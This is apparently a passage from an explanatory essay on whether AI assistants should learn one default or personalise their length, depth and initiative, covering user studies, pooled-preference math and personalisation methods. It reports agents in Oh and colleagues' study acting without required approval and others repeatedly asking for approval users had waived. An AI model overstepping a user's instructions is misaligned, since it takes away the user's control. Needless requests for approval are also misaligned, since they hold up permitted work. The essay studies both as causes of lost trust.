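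Pu and colleagues also tested rules for when to step in. Programmers took up about two thirds of the offers made after they ran their program. A pause in typing was a poor trigger, since people who stopped were often thinking hard. The rate of disruptions per interaction was about three times as high when participants were writing new code as when they were debugging. Individuals still differed. Three participants welcomed unprompted feedback after an error, while two opposed it because they feared it would introduce more errors.

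What people ask for also depends on what they have just used. Participants in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) got help either by pressing a button or automatically on a timer. Some with the button wanted the AI to step in when they struggled, and one with the timer wanted a button. Neither group knew about the other version. Users who complain about too little or too much initiative may therefore be reacting to the current setting, and might make the opposite complaint if it changed.

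### The right content at the wrong depth

Whether an assistant's initiative seems welcome can depend on how good the result is. Oh and colleagues separated the effect of initiative from that of the result in a study with 30 students and professionals, most of whom had used AI agents. Participants read scenarios in which a user had told an agent either to get approval or to go ahead without it. They then chose which of two agents they would rather give the task to.

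When both agents produced equally good work, participants chose the one that had followed the instruction in 88.3% of comparisons. In the harder comparisons, one agent did better on content and the other on depth of intervention. For example, one user wanted to confirm every calendar entry for a language class. One agent prepared complete notes but added the entry without asking, while the other asked first but left out the translation of one phrase.

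When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that followed instructions but left the work incomplete in 68.3% of 60 comparisons. When the user had delegated the task, they chose it in only 15.0% of 60, usually tolerating unwanted requests for approval from the agent that completed the work. Participants thus penalized agents far more for overstepping an instruction than for excessive caution.

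This asymmetry gives developers a reason to err towards asking when they don't know what a user wants, but unwanted questions can also reduce trust. Participants also followed agents through a simulated week, rating their trust from 1 to 5. Trust fell when agents kept asking for approval that the user didn't want to be asked for, as well as when they repeatedly acted without authorisation, even though the work was always correct. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent switched from following the user's preference to ignoring it, and rose by 1.27 when it switched back. One participant stopped trusting an agent that asked twice more after being told not to.

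These results show how much people mind when an agent disregards a user's instruction. Because the scenarios supplied the users' preferences, the results don't show how many people want to approve each action. Participants favoured the obedient agent about as strongly when the instruction differed from their own preference (90.6%) as when it matched (85.7%). People who disagree about how much initiative an assistant should take may still agree that it should respect the user's choice.

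The study also found that timing strongly affected whether participants would accept help. They would accept correct help that competed with the user's current work in only 26.7% of cases, but would accept help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even though it needed correcting the next morning. An assistant can take a lot of initiative and still rarely interrupt.

### Whether experts want less help

In the Claude Code logs, the more expert the user, the more actions each prompt set off, even after the controls. This suggests that experts want more from an assistant, at least for delegated work, even though they know more themselves. The interruptions suggest that people who delegate more still monitor the agent.

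*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, compared eight experts with twelve novices. The experts tended to divide a task into parts, direct the AI through them and review the results critically. Novices more often pasted the task in and accepted what came back. In one sense the novices delegated more, because they gave up the decisions as well as the labour. They also tended to overestimate how involved they would be, while the experts judged this about right. A novice's stated wish for control may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use an assistant.

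Experts don't always delegate large jobs. Several senior developers in *From Junior to Senior* (2026) gave the AI small, closely specified jobs and insisted on minimal changes that they could review. This conflicts with the long chains of actions in the expert sessions, but it fits with experts' habit of making the decisions themselves. The size of the job may depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An expert could let an agent work for an hour on a disposable script and still check every line of a change to software that other teams rely on.

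The evidence that experts want less explanation is weaker. The architect who wanted no explanatory text is only one person. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) reports that novices asked an exam assistant more questions, while experts mostly used it as a sanity check. Both are consistent with people needing less explanation in a field they know, though an expert checking an unfamiliar change may need a lot.

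These findings suggest that experts tend to want less explanation and to delegate more work, while keeping control of the plan. A single setting for "amount of help" would not capture these preferences, because it would raise or lower explanation and work together. The expertise also has to be specific to the task, as in Anthropic's ratings, where a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a beginner.

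### How little rater data there is

There is far less direct evidence on initiative than on length. Researchers can measure length in any collection of rated answers by counting words, and MultiPref and HelpSteer2 alone contain about 22,000 pairs, each with several raters. The direct evidence on initiative consists of 229 offers in the field study, 398 in the Codellaborator experiment, and 120 comparisons of content against depth. Claude Code's logs are vast, but they record what people did with one product, not which of several possible actions they would have preferred.

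Some existing training data records whether people welcome offers of help. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ProactiveBench, in which people accepted or rejected such offers and a reward model learned from their decisions. Those decisions don't show whether a person would have preferred a question or a finished change. Xuan and colleagues compared existing datasets and found none that combined varied users, repeated sessions, labelled preferences and realistic daily activities. They generated their own with 1,000 simulated people, which provides plenty of training material but can't establish how much real people differ.

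None of these studies had several people judge all four choices at the same moment in a task and then judge them again on another day. They therefore provide no measure of how users differ over initiative comparable to the 39% of MultiPref pairs on which raters diverged or the estimated spread in length weights. Such data would also be harder to collect, because raters experience an answer's length by reading it but don't lose their train of thought by reading about an interruption.

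Replacing human raters with models could make the gap worse. Oh and colleagues had two language models rate how much a user would trust various agents. The ratings correlated strongly with the quality of the agents' work (0.70) but only weakly with whether the agents kept to the level of initiative the user preferred (0.23). A developer who trained on such ratings would reward good work but largely miss the overstepping that reduced human participants' trust in the agents.

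## The case for one default learned from everyone's ratings

Developers can accept that people want different amounts of help and still train one default on everyone's ratings. The case for doing so is that people agree about most of what makes an answer good, much of what a person needs is clear from their request, one behaviour is easier to test than many, and anyone who dislikes the default can ask for more or less help.

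Some of the best evidence of agreement comes from a paper that argues against pooling. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) coded the values that PRISM's 1,500 participants requested or rejected when the opening survey asked them to tell an AI how to behave. About 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached a quarter. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale take this as a sign that different people want different things. Yet participants seldom opposed what others requested. Supporters outnumbered opponents by 729 to 0 for truthfulness, 331 to 4 for politeness, and 291 to 1 for answers that are easy to understand. Human-like behaviour was an exception, with 131 for and 76 against.

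The texts averaged 40 words, so omitting a value is weak evidence of opposing it. Participants who agreed on a broad value could still disagree about details. Some who wanted truth meant expert consensus, while others meant unpopular views. The coding also didn't cover specific requests for brevity. The ratings are more informative about length. Most PRISM raters rated longer answers at least somewhat higher, and personal information improved predictions of their ratings by at most 0.13 percentage points.

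A shared policy can still give users different answers based on how they word their requests. A programmer who pastes an error message and names the suspect function probably needs less explanation than someone who asks what a test is. Chen and colleagues found that people rewarded length more when their own messages were long, which suggests that message length is one such cue. This approach doesn't work when two people type the same words but want different things.

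A developer with a fixed number of test conversations can test a single default more thoroughly than many variants. Suppose the developer can run 18,000 tests. If a single default passes them all, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 6,000 conversations. Offering three lengths, three levels of initiative and two levels of technical detail would create 18 variants, with 1,000 tests each. If a variant passes all of its tests, the developer can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once in 330 conversations. The actual loss of assurance is smaller because variants of one model share many of their faults, but a fault that appears in only one variant becomes easier to miss. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add that a universal policy may be preferable where a widely accepted standard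 of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

The main objection to pooling is that it counts preferences without considering how strong they are. Suppose an assistant serves casual users and experts, and the two groups value a long and a brief answer to the same request as follows.

| | Share of users | Value of long answer | Value of brief answer |
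|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Experts | 40% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average over all users | | 0.44 | 0.66 |

Each rater always picks the answer they value more, so 60% of the labels favour the long one. The best-fitting reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With β = 0.1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the odds of a long answer become e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives it about 98% of the time. Users get an average value of about 0.44, compared with 0.66 if everyone got brief answers. Brief answers would lower the value for each casual user by only 0.1 and raise it for each expert by 0.7, but the policy favours long ones because casual users are the majority.

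Keeping only the majority label for each pair widens the reward gap between long and brief answers. With three randomly chosen raters per pair, the long answer wins 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the labels, and the gap rises to 0.61. With five raters it wins 68.3%, and the gap is 0.77. Brief answers make up about 1 response in 59 with single labels, 1 in 450 with three raters and 1 in 2,100 with five. With a very large panel, practically every label would favour the long answer, so adding raters makes the minority harder to see.

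The developer can't detect the problem from the labels. Suppose the casual users valued the long answer at 0.9 and the brief one at 0.2, while the experts valued them at 0.5 and 0.6. The votes would still split 60 to 40, but the long answer would now be worth 0.74 on average and the brief one only 0.36. A method that uses only these labels has to treat both populations alike, so it will choose the worse answer for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without the hidden context, even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value. They imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Pooled training removes this information, which saves most users a little reading but leaves poorer students without advice they badly need.

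Cues in the request can recover much of the lost value. Suppose the wording identifies a user's group correctly four times in five. Then 86% of requests that look casual come from casual users, and 73% of those that look expert come from experts. Ordinary pooled training would teach the assistant to answer casual-looking requests at length and expert-looking ones briefly, without data on who each user was. This would raise the average value from 0.44 to 0.65.

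### What hesitation reveals

The example is also harsh in assuming that raters never waver. When people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally, their hesitation carries information about how much they care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their analysis by giving each rater a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (value of A − value of B))

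The number s measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but here β is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.) In their example, raters would choose the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time, which makes s about 4.6.

At that level, casual users choose the long answer 61% of the time and experts 4% of the time. The long answer gets only 38% of all votes, so pooled training favours the brief one, as it should. Since experts almost never choose the long answer, it wins a majority only if casual users choose it more than five times in six. Their preference is so mild that they may well be less consistent than that, in which case pooling would work better than the first calculation suggests.

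Even though users with weak preferences vote less consistently, a majority that gains a little can still outvote a minority that loses a lot. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) analyses a case in which 70% of users gain a little from an option and 30% lose a lot. If the majority gains 1 and the minority loses 3, on a scale where a user who gains 1 chooses the option 73% of the time, the average effect is −0.2, yet the option gets 53% of the votes. If the minority lost 30 instead, the average would fall to −8.3 and the option would still get 51%. Once people are certain to vote against an option, disliking it more doesn't change their votes.

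Aouad and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, pooled training weights each person by the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), averaged over pairs. A rater who is evenly torn gets a weight of 0.25, and one who is 99% certain gets about 0.01. Their remedy, the sign estimator, trains the reward model only on whether it ranks the two answers in the order the rater chose. They prove that this recovers the average ranking if tastes are symmetric, meaning departures from the average are equally common in both directions. A bell curve of length weights would satisfy this condition, but the two groups in the table don't, because their preferences for the long answer lie 0.32 above the average and 0.48 below it.

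In a test with simulated people modelled on real ones, standard pooled training agreed with the population's average preference on 88% of pairs, a respectable result for a method that ignores differences between people. The sign estimator raised this to 92%. The test didn't require symmetric tastes. When tastes are symmetric, majority labels also identify the option people prefer on average, though aggregation exaggerates the size of the gap between options.

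### Three or more candidate answers

With more than two answers, vote shares alone no longer determine the result. If raters compare pairs drawn at random, pooled training ranks the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another candidate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that this ranking matches the ranking by average value when people's departures from the average behave like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. That condition is plausible when raters differ only in small, idiosyncratic ways. It's less plausible for length, because someone who likes a 400-word answer more than average probably likes a 50-word answer less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which most people prefer the answer with the higher average value in every pair, but pooled training still ranks two answers in the wrong order.

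Shirali and colleagues illustrate the problem with summaries of three lengths. One type of user values long, medium and short summaries at 4, 1 and 0. A second type reverses these values, and a third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The types are equally common, so the average values are 1.33 for long and short and 1 for medium. But the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons against each of the others, so pooled training ranks it first by a tiny margin. With β = 0.1 and a starting policy that chooses each length equally often, the pooled policy would choose the medium summary 36% of the time, while a policy trained on the average values would choose it about 2% of the time. In this case pooling does little to promote the medium summary, and its main failure is that it fails to shift toward the long and short ones, which users value more on average.

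Borda count also depends on which answers raters compare. Shirali and colleagues tested this with 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating how much groups of respondents valued each option. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top choice for 136. So if a developer's model starts producing more long candidate answers, the default could change even if raters' tastes stay the same.

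Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their rankings. In the earlier example of three repairs to a failing test, 40% of raters liked the bare fix best, but the explained fix won with 62.5% of its comparisons. If 25% of all raters, all from this group, falsely ranked the explained fix last, its share would drop to 50% and the bare fix would win with 52.5%. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback shapes the product have more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) discusses random dictatorship as a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. Under this rule, one randomly drawn person's ranking decides the outcome. For the casual users and experts, it would produce long answers 60% of the time, with an average value of 0.53.

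### Aiming for the average

If pooled votes are the wrong target, the developer needs another way to combine users' scores. Shirali and colleagues start from the fact that choices reveal only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score that experts give should not change how the combined score ranks the answers. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the different types' scores reliably keeps the ranking unchanged. This rules out max-min rules, which protect the worst-off type. Weighting each person equally gives the average score.

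The proof concerns what comparison data can support, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the weights is a social and political question. The approach also infers how much people care from how consistently they choose, so it can overestimate how much a careful rater cares and underestimate how much a distracted one does.

Learning the average requires some information about who chose what. Even knowing that two judgments came from the same person helps, because it allows a better approximation:

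average chance of choosing A over B ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

Here m is the average difference between the two answers' scores, V is how much that difference varies between people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard pooled training in effect keeps only σ(m). Linked judgments let a developer estimate V and correct for it without learning anything else about the raters.

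There is an exact method if one rater from each of several equally common types judges every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that the raters all choose A rather than all choose B are e raised to the sum of their score differences, so a developer can work out that sum, and then the average, from the unanimous labels. But this method discards every pair on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, no method that trains the policy directly on such labels, as DPO does, can use the divided pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores. A developer may therefore need much of the data required for personalisation just to build the best shared default.

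It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues relabelled a public collection of chatbot conversations using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A pooled reward model matched the true average on 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained only on labels that all three types agreed on. For policies trained directly, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. In both cases, ignoring the types lowered the match rate by about four percentage points, even though the types were designed to have conflicting tastes in length. Real people's tastes may be harder to separate into types.

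### How bad pooling can get

Gölz and colleagues examine the worst case with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = highest average value any single policy could reach ÷ average value the trained policy reaches

For the casual users and experts, always giving the long answer has a distortion of 0.66/0.44 = 1.5. Gölz and colleagues assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and that raters choose by the noisy rule with sharpness s. If each rater judges one pair and there are many candidates, no training method can guarantee a distortion lower than:

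(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

At s = 4.6 this is about 2.3, so users might get only 43% of the achievable value. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers the others. With the right group sizes, the labels split evenly on every pair of answers, so no amount of data will reveal that the special answer has the highest average value.

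Standard pooled training has a weaker guarantee. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, its distortion is at most the square of that bound, or about 5.5 at s = 4.6. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with s, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to show raters, it has no upper limit. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no permitted rival would beat on average in head-to-head votes, and it achieves the best possible guarantee. But it doesn't help the experts in the original example, because with two answers and raters who never hesitate, it also follows the majority.

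These bounds give the worst case across possible populations and don't estimate the loss in an actual assistant. The analysis treats one request at a time, so it leaves out what a reward model learns from similar requests. Even a distortion of 1 wouldn't mean that everyone is satisfied, because distortion compares a policy with the best single policy. In the example, that best policy gives everyone brief answers, including the 60% who prefer long ones.

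A default that raises average satisfaction can also lower it for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, turned 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees into simulated comparisons, one per person, and used them to learn a single set of probabilities for serving each coffee. Compared with serving the four at random, the learned mix raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. The result may overstate the problem for assistants, because users can reword a request to get a different response and the coffee drinkers had no similar option.

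### Why pooled answers grow longer

Pooling ratings can also make answers longer, and would do so even if every rater had the same mild preference for length. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, found that human raters in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset tended to choose longer answers. GPT-4, a leading model at the time, favored longer answers more strongly when it was used in place of the human raters. It usually agreed with them when they had chosen the longer answer, but often picked the longer answer when they had chosen the shorter one.

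Training turns a slight leaning into a large change. Suppose the starting policy's answers follow a bell curve with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and raters choose an answer that is 50 words longer 55% of the time. The score then rises by ln(0.55/0.45)/50, or about 0.004 per word. For a bell curve, the training objective shifts the average length by a simple amount:

shift = score per word × variance of length / β

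With β = 0.1, the shift is 0.004 × 2,500 / 0.1 = 100 words. The new average of 300 words is longer than about 98% of the original answers, even though raters chose the shorter answer 45% of the time. Raters never said they wanted 300 words. The reward model extended their preference between ordinary answers to lengths that were rare in its training data.

Developers can subtract a penalty for length from each score:

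corrected score = r − λ × length

They can also estimate the effect of length while fitting the reward model, then leave it out when training the policy:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + w × (length of A − length of B))

In this version, w accounts for the raters' average preference for length, and q is meant to capture everything else. Both corrections can stop the drift, but they risk removing useful content along with padding, since longer answers often contain more of both. Saito and colleagues also found that the relation between length and GPT-4's preferences varied across writing tasks, so the same correction may be too strong for some requests and too weak for others.

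Neither correction reduces the disagreement, because subtracting the average weight people give to length doesn't change how far each person's weight is from that average. In PRISM, subtracting the average would make the pooled score independent of length, but if people's weights follow a bell curve, about nine in ten would still prefer longer answers.

For the casual users and experts, a penalty of 0.405 on the long answer cancels its lead. The policy then picks each length half the time, for an average value of 0.55. Doubling the penalty makes 98% of answers brief and raises the average to almost 0.66. But in the population where casual users had the strong preference, the doubled penalty would reduce the average from about 0.73 to 0.37. The correct penalty depends on how much each group cares, which the votes don't record.

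### Asking for less or more

Much of the case for a shared default therefore depends on how easily people can override it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that participants often distinguished between what an assistant should do by default and on request. One wrote that it "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", and another ruled out abusive language "unless expressly requested". They don't report how many people drew this distinction, and the survey question had invited participants to describe how the AI should adapt to different contexts.

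Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale see this as a reason against pooling, because a choice between two answers can't express a condition such as "only if I ask". No single comparison can, but a single policy can still follow the condition, since an instruction to be brief is part of the request. The training data would need to include many requests with and without such instructions, judged by raters who reward the assistant for following them.

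Letting users ask for a different length can even reverse which default is better. Let c be the value a user loses by asking, including the time spent on the unwanted answer, on the same scale as the table. If the default is long, experts will ask for brevity whenever c is below 0.7, and the average value is 0.72 − 0.4c. If the default is brief, casual users will ask for more only when c is below 0.1, which gives an average of 0.72 − 0.6c. Above that they accept brief answers, and the average is 0.66. The long default, which the majority prefers, was worse when nobody could ask, but it is better whenever c is below 0.15, because the experts, whom it suits least, have the most to gain by asking.

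This is probably the best argument for a shared default, and it works better for verbosity than for proactivity. A user who gets three unwanted paragraphs can skip them and ask for a shorter answer next time, but if the assistant has renamed variables across a project, the user has to find the changes, check them and perhaps undo them, so c is much higher. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study minded overstepping more than needless requests for approval, so they would have reason to want a cautious default for actions even if most users preferred a bolder one.

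The argument also assumes that users know they can ask and that the assistant complies. Even then, the burden of asking falls entirely on the people whom the default doesn't suit, and an expert who wants brevity has to request it in every conversation. The assistant could remember the request, but its behaviour would then depend on who is asking.

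## The case for fitting the assistant to each user

An assistant that remembers one person's request for brevity already treats that person differently from everyone else. Supporters of personalisation want to extend this, so that experts get short answers without asking each time and beginners get explanations they wouldn't have known to request.

### Why the average user may not exist

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may match no real person, and compares this to making shoes in a single size. If half of an assistant's users want about 50 words and the other half about 350, a 200-word answer matches the average but is about 150 words too long or too short for every user.

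Pooled training often favors the majority's preference over a compromise, but most users can still be in the minority on something. Suppose a default suits 60% of users on length, 60% on technical depth and 60% on how often it asks questions. If these preferences are independent, the default suits only 22% of users on all three (0.6³). Another 6% are in the minority on all three, and they are the people Gârbacea worries about most. These figures count mismatches but don't measure how much each one bothers the user, and many preferences are mild.

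Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, identify the assumption behind pooling, which they call preference uniformity:

P(A preferred to B | x, u) = P(A preferred to B | x)

In words, knowing who the user is would not change the prediction. They prove that when a majority and a minority differ, the pooled prediction is further from the minority's true preference than from the majority's, and that the distance grows as the majority gets larger. In the earlier example with raters who sometimes waver, the pooled figure for the long answer was 23 points away from the casual users' true rate and 34 points from the experts'.

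Averages can also mislead when people compare whole models. Garbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) found in *Personalized Benchmarking* that aggregate benchmarks fail to capture most users' individual preferences. Topic and style features together helped predict which models each person would rank highest. But a shared assistant can identify the topic from the request, so part of the difference between users' rankings doesn't call for personalisation.

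Defenders of pooling can reply that hundreds of millions of people already use shared assistants and seem satisfied. Gârbacea answers that these users have never tried the alternative, and that average satisfaction can be high even when the assistant serves a minority badly. Gârbacea also claims that personalisation helps people with unusual tastes without making the assistant worse for anyone else. This is true only if the assistant identifies tastes correctly, since a casual user mistaken for an expert is worse off than before.

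### What may vary and what stays fixed

Gârbacea would let verbosity, tone, format and the expertise an answer assumes vary freely, because they mainly affect the person reading. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection against harm to other people would stay the same for everyone. On value-laden or sensitive topics, Gârbacea would allow adaptation only with safeguards, such as letting users see and contest what the assistant has learned about them.

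Verbosity can affect more than style. Someone who wants one-line answers about medicines still needs to hear about a dangerous combination, so the assistant should shorten the explanation but keep the warning. Proactivity, which Gârbacea doesn't classify, can affect only the user or other people too. Asking a question takes only the user's time, but renaming variables in a shared project affects everyone who works on it, so the assistant can't consider only one programmer's preference for bold help.

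Fixed limits also partly answer the argument that a single default is easier to test. Developers can check every variant against the same list, though the number of variants stays the same. Gârbacea adds that pooled assistants already behave inconsistently across users and contexts. That is a fair point, but it doesn't make personalised assistants easier to audit.

### Settings and custom instructions

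The most direct way to learn what users want is to let them say so. A settings menu might offer short or detailed answers, and custom instructions let users describe what they want in their own words. The software adds these choices to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Kirk and colleagues describe adding information about the user to the system prompt as the typical method in deployed products. Claude Code's permission settings similarly let users choose how much it can do without asking.

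Settings need no personal training data, and users can see and change them. New users get the shared default until they choose something else. But people must find the setting and know what they want before they have much experience with the assistant. A global setting also applies to every task, and a programmer who chooses "brief" because of long-winded code reviews may not want brief help with a tax form.

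### A profile in the prompt

Software can also write the instructions itself from a profile of the user, which might include a stated occupation, comments on earlier answers or a summary of past conversations. Ordinary summaries often keep the wrong details. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test in which half the simulated users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained summariser wrote that one user liked short, factual information, but left out which animal the user preferred.

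Their method, PLUS, trains the summariser to write profiles that help predict people's choices. The summariser reads a user's past conversations and writes a short text, z. A reward model then scores two new answers with z in front of it, and the summariser receives a reward of:

log σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z))

Here A is the answer the user chose and B is the other one. The expression is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the user's choice. A summary that raises this probability from 50% to 80% raises the reward from −0.69 to −0.22. The two models train in turn, so the summariser learns which details the reward model can use while the reward model learns to use them.

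In a harder test, each simulated user valued either helpfulness or honesty. The reward model predicted 69% of choices with PLUS, compared with 58% for a pooled model. Training the summariser mattered more than its general ability. With summaries by GPT-4o, a much larger model that Nam and colleagues did not train for the task, the reward model predicted only 59%.

PLUS gained much less with real people. For PRISM participants whose other conversations were in the training data, it predicted 62.9% of choices in held-out conversations, compared with 59.8% for the pooled model. People's tastes in PRISM are less clear-cut than those of simulated users, and some summaries were too vague to help. One described a preference for a balance between detail and brevity, which would fit almost anyone.

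The summariser needs a new user's first conversations before it can write a profile. It can then do so without further training, but the benefit varies. The trained reward models predicted poorly for PRISM participants who were not in their training data. When Nam and colleagues gave the summaries to GPT-4o instead, its accuracy on new participants rose from 66% to 72%, but the stronger GPT-4.1 scored 74% with or without them.

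The summaries changed what assistants wrote. For a user who preferred practical suggestions to lengthy explanations, a response shrank from 166 words to 56. GPT-4o's responses with a summary beat its ordinary responses in 72% of comparisons, although the judge was a reward model trained on participants' survey answers. GPT-4o sometimes used the summaries clumsily. In a discussion of welfare cuts, it told a user that its conclusion took account of how much they valued safety.

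Profiles also have to separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. Gârbacea counts communication style and expertise as relatively stable, and urgency and depth of information as dependent on context. Preferences about length seem to be partly stable and partly dependent on context, since half of the estimated variation in PRISM's length weights was between conversations by the same person. A profile that records "likes long answers" after one conversation could therefore be wrong in the next.

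### A learned code for each user

People can't always put their preferences into words. Li, Lipton and Liu therefore learn a code for each user from that user's ratings, and train it together with the policy. Their method, personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO), extends the DPO method that trains a policy directly on pairs of answers. For a pair in which user u preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, define a margin:

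m(u) = β log[π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)]

The first ratio compares how likely the trained policy is to give this user the preferred answer with how likely the starting policy was to give it to anyone. The second does the same for the rejected answer. The margin is positive if training has raised the preferred answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected one's, and β has its usual role as the price of moving away from the starting policy. Training then minimises:

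loss = −average of [α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))]

The function σ turns the margin into the probability that the user would make the choice they made. The logarithm of this probability is close to zero when the model gives the user's choice a high probability, and strongly negative when it gives it a low one. Suppose training has doubled the chance of a brief answer for an expert and halved the chance of a long one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × ln 2 − 0.1 × ln 0.5 = 0.14, so the model gives the expert's choice of the brief answer a probability of only 53%. If the expert nearly always chooses brief answers, training will keep increasing the margin.

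The second term repeats the calculation for u₀, a generic user, so each rating teaches the model about both the person who gave it and people in general. The weight α sets the balance between the two. With α = 0, the method uses only the generic-user term and reduces to pooled DPO. With α = 1, the generic code gets no training, so the assistant would have no sensible default for new users.

In the version that Kirk and colleagues trained on PRISM, the code that precedes each request consists of ten vectors of the kind a language model uses to represent pieces of words, like ten extra words that no person could read. Each code is a mixture of components that all users share:

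code for user i = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_K V_K

The components V₁ to V_K are learned from everyone's ratings, and only the K weights are specific to each person. If many people's ratings have already produced a component that makes answers shorter, a person's own ratings are needed only to estimate how much of it to use. Li, Lipton and Liu also allow for clusters of users with similar tastes, an approach that needs less data from each person but treats everyone in a cluster more alike.

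A new user gets the generic code, which gives them a version of the shared default. To personalize the assistant further, a developer has to collect ratings from that user and fit a new set of weights. Once a code exists, running it takes little compute. In tests by Kirk and colleagues, written profiles used 38 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as trained models did. But a user can't read a code to check what the assistant has learned, or delete one mistaken assumption from it.

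### Personal weights on shared qualities

Developers can also personalise the reward model, by building each user's score from qualities that everyone shares:

r(x, y, u) = w₁(u) × f₁(x, y) + w₂(u) × f₂(x, y) + … + w_K(u) × f_K(x, y)

Here f₁ to f_K measure qualities of the answer, and the weights record how much this user cares about each. Suppose the long answer scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for brevity, while the brief one scores 0.4 and 0.9. A user with a weight of 1 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity gives the long answer 0.92 and the brief one 0.58. A second user, with weights of 0.3 and 1, gives them 0.37 and 1.02. The two users agree about how complete and how brief each answer is, and differ only in how much they care about each quality. In practice the qualities are usually patterns learned from ratings, and may not match anything we have a name for.

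With this structure, the assistant needs to learn only a few numbers about a new user. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues choose the questions that will be most informative about that user. A choice between two responses with the same content but different lengths reveals a user's taste for length much better than a choice between two that also differ in accuracy and tone. PRISM's ratings mixed length, accuracy and tone together, which helps explain why they revealed so little about any one person's taste for length.

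Personal rewards can also call for a different training method. GRPO, a common method, scores each response relative to others generated at the same time. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead scores each response relative to past rewards from the preference group that the response is meant to serve. This version learned faster and reached higher rewards than standard GRPO.

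### Asking before answering

An assistant that has no history with a user can ask what they want before answering. In *PrefDisco*, Li, Bose and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this well without special training. They gave 21 models problems from ten benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Each problem came with simulated users who had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as plain language or extra reassurance. The models could take up to five turns, and the simulated users answered questions but volunteered nothing more.

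Other models graded each response on every preference that mattered to the user, and the grades were combined into a weighted average. A user might put a weight of 0.7 on plain language and 0.3 on reassurance. A response graded 4 and 2 would then score 3.4. To measure the benefit of asking, Li, Bose and colleagues compared three responses by the same model:

benefit = 100 × (score after asking − score of generic answer) / (score when told the preferences − score of generic answer)

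A benefit of 100 means that asking worked as well as receiving the full list of preferences, and 0 means that asking did no better than giving a generic answer. If the generic answer scores 3, the answer based on the full list scores 4, and the answer after asking scores 3.2, the benefit is 20.

In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark, or 29%, the benefit was negative. Models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, then changed parts of the answer that had already suited the user. Asking more questions went with better results overall, but when models had to ask a fixed number, a higher number improved results in social reasoning and worsened them in mathematics and science.

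Adapting to the user also made answers less accurate. Models got 65.2% of problems right with generic answers and 60.1% after asking users about their preferences. Accuracy fell to 61.8% even when models received the preferences in advance, so most of the loss came from following preferences while solving the problem. Written profiles in the prompt could reduce accuracy in the same way. Newer models may be better at doing both at once, but the result is a reason to check correctness whenever an assistant personalises explanations.

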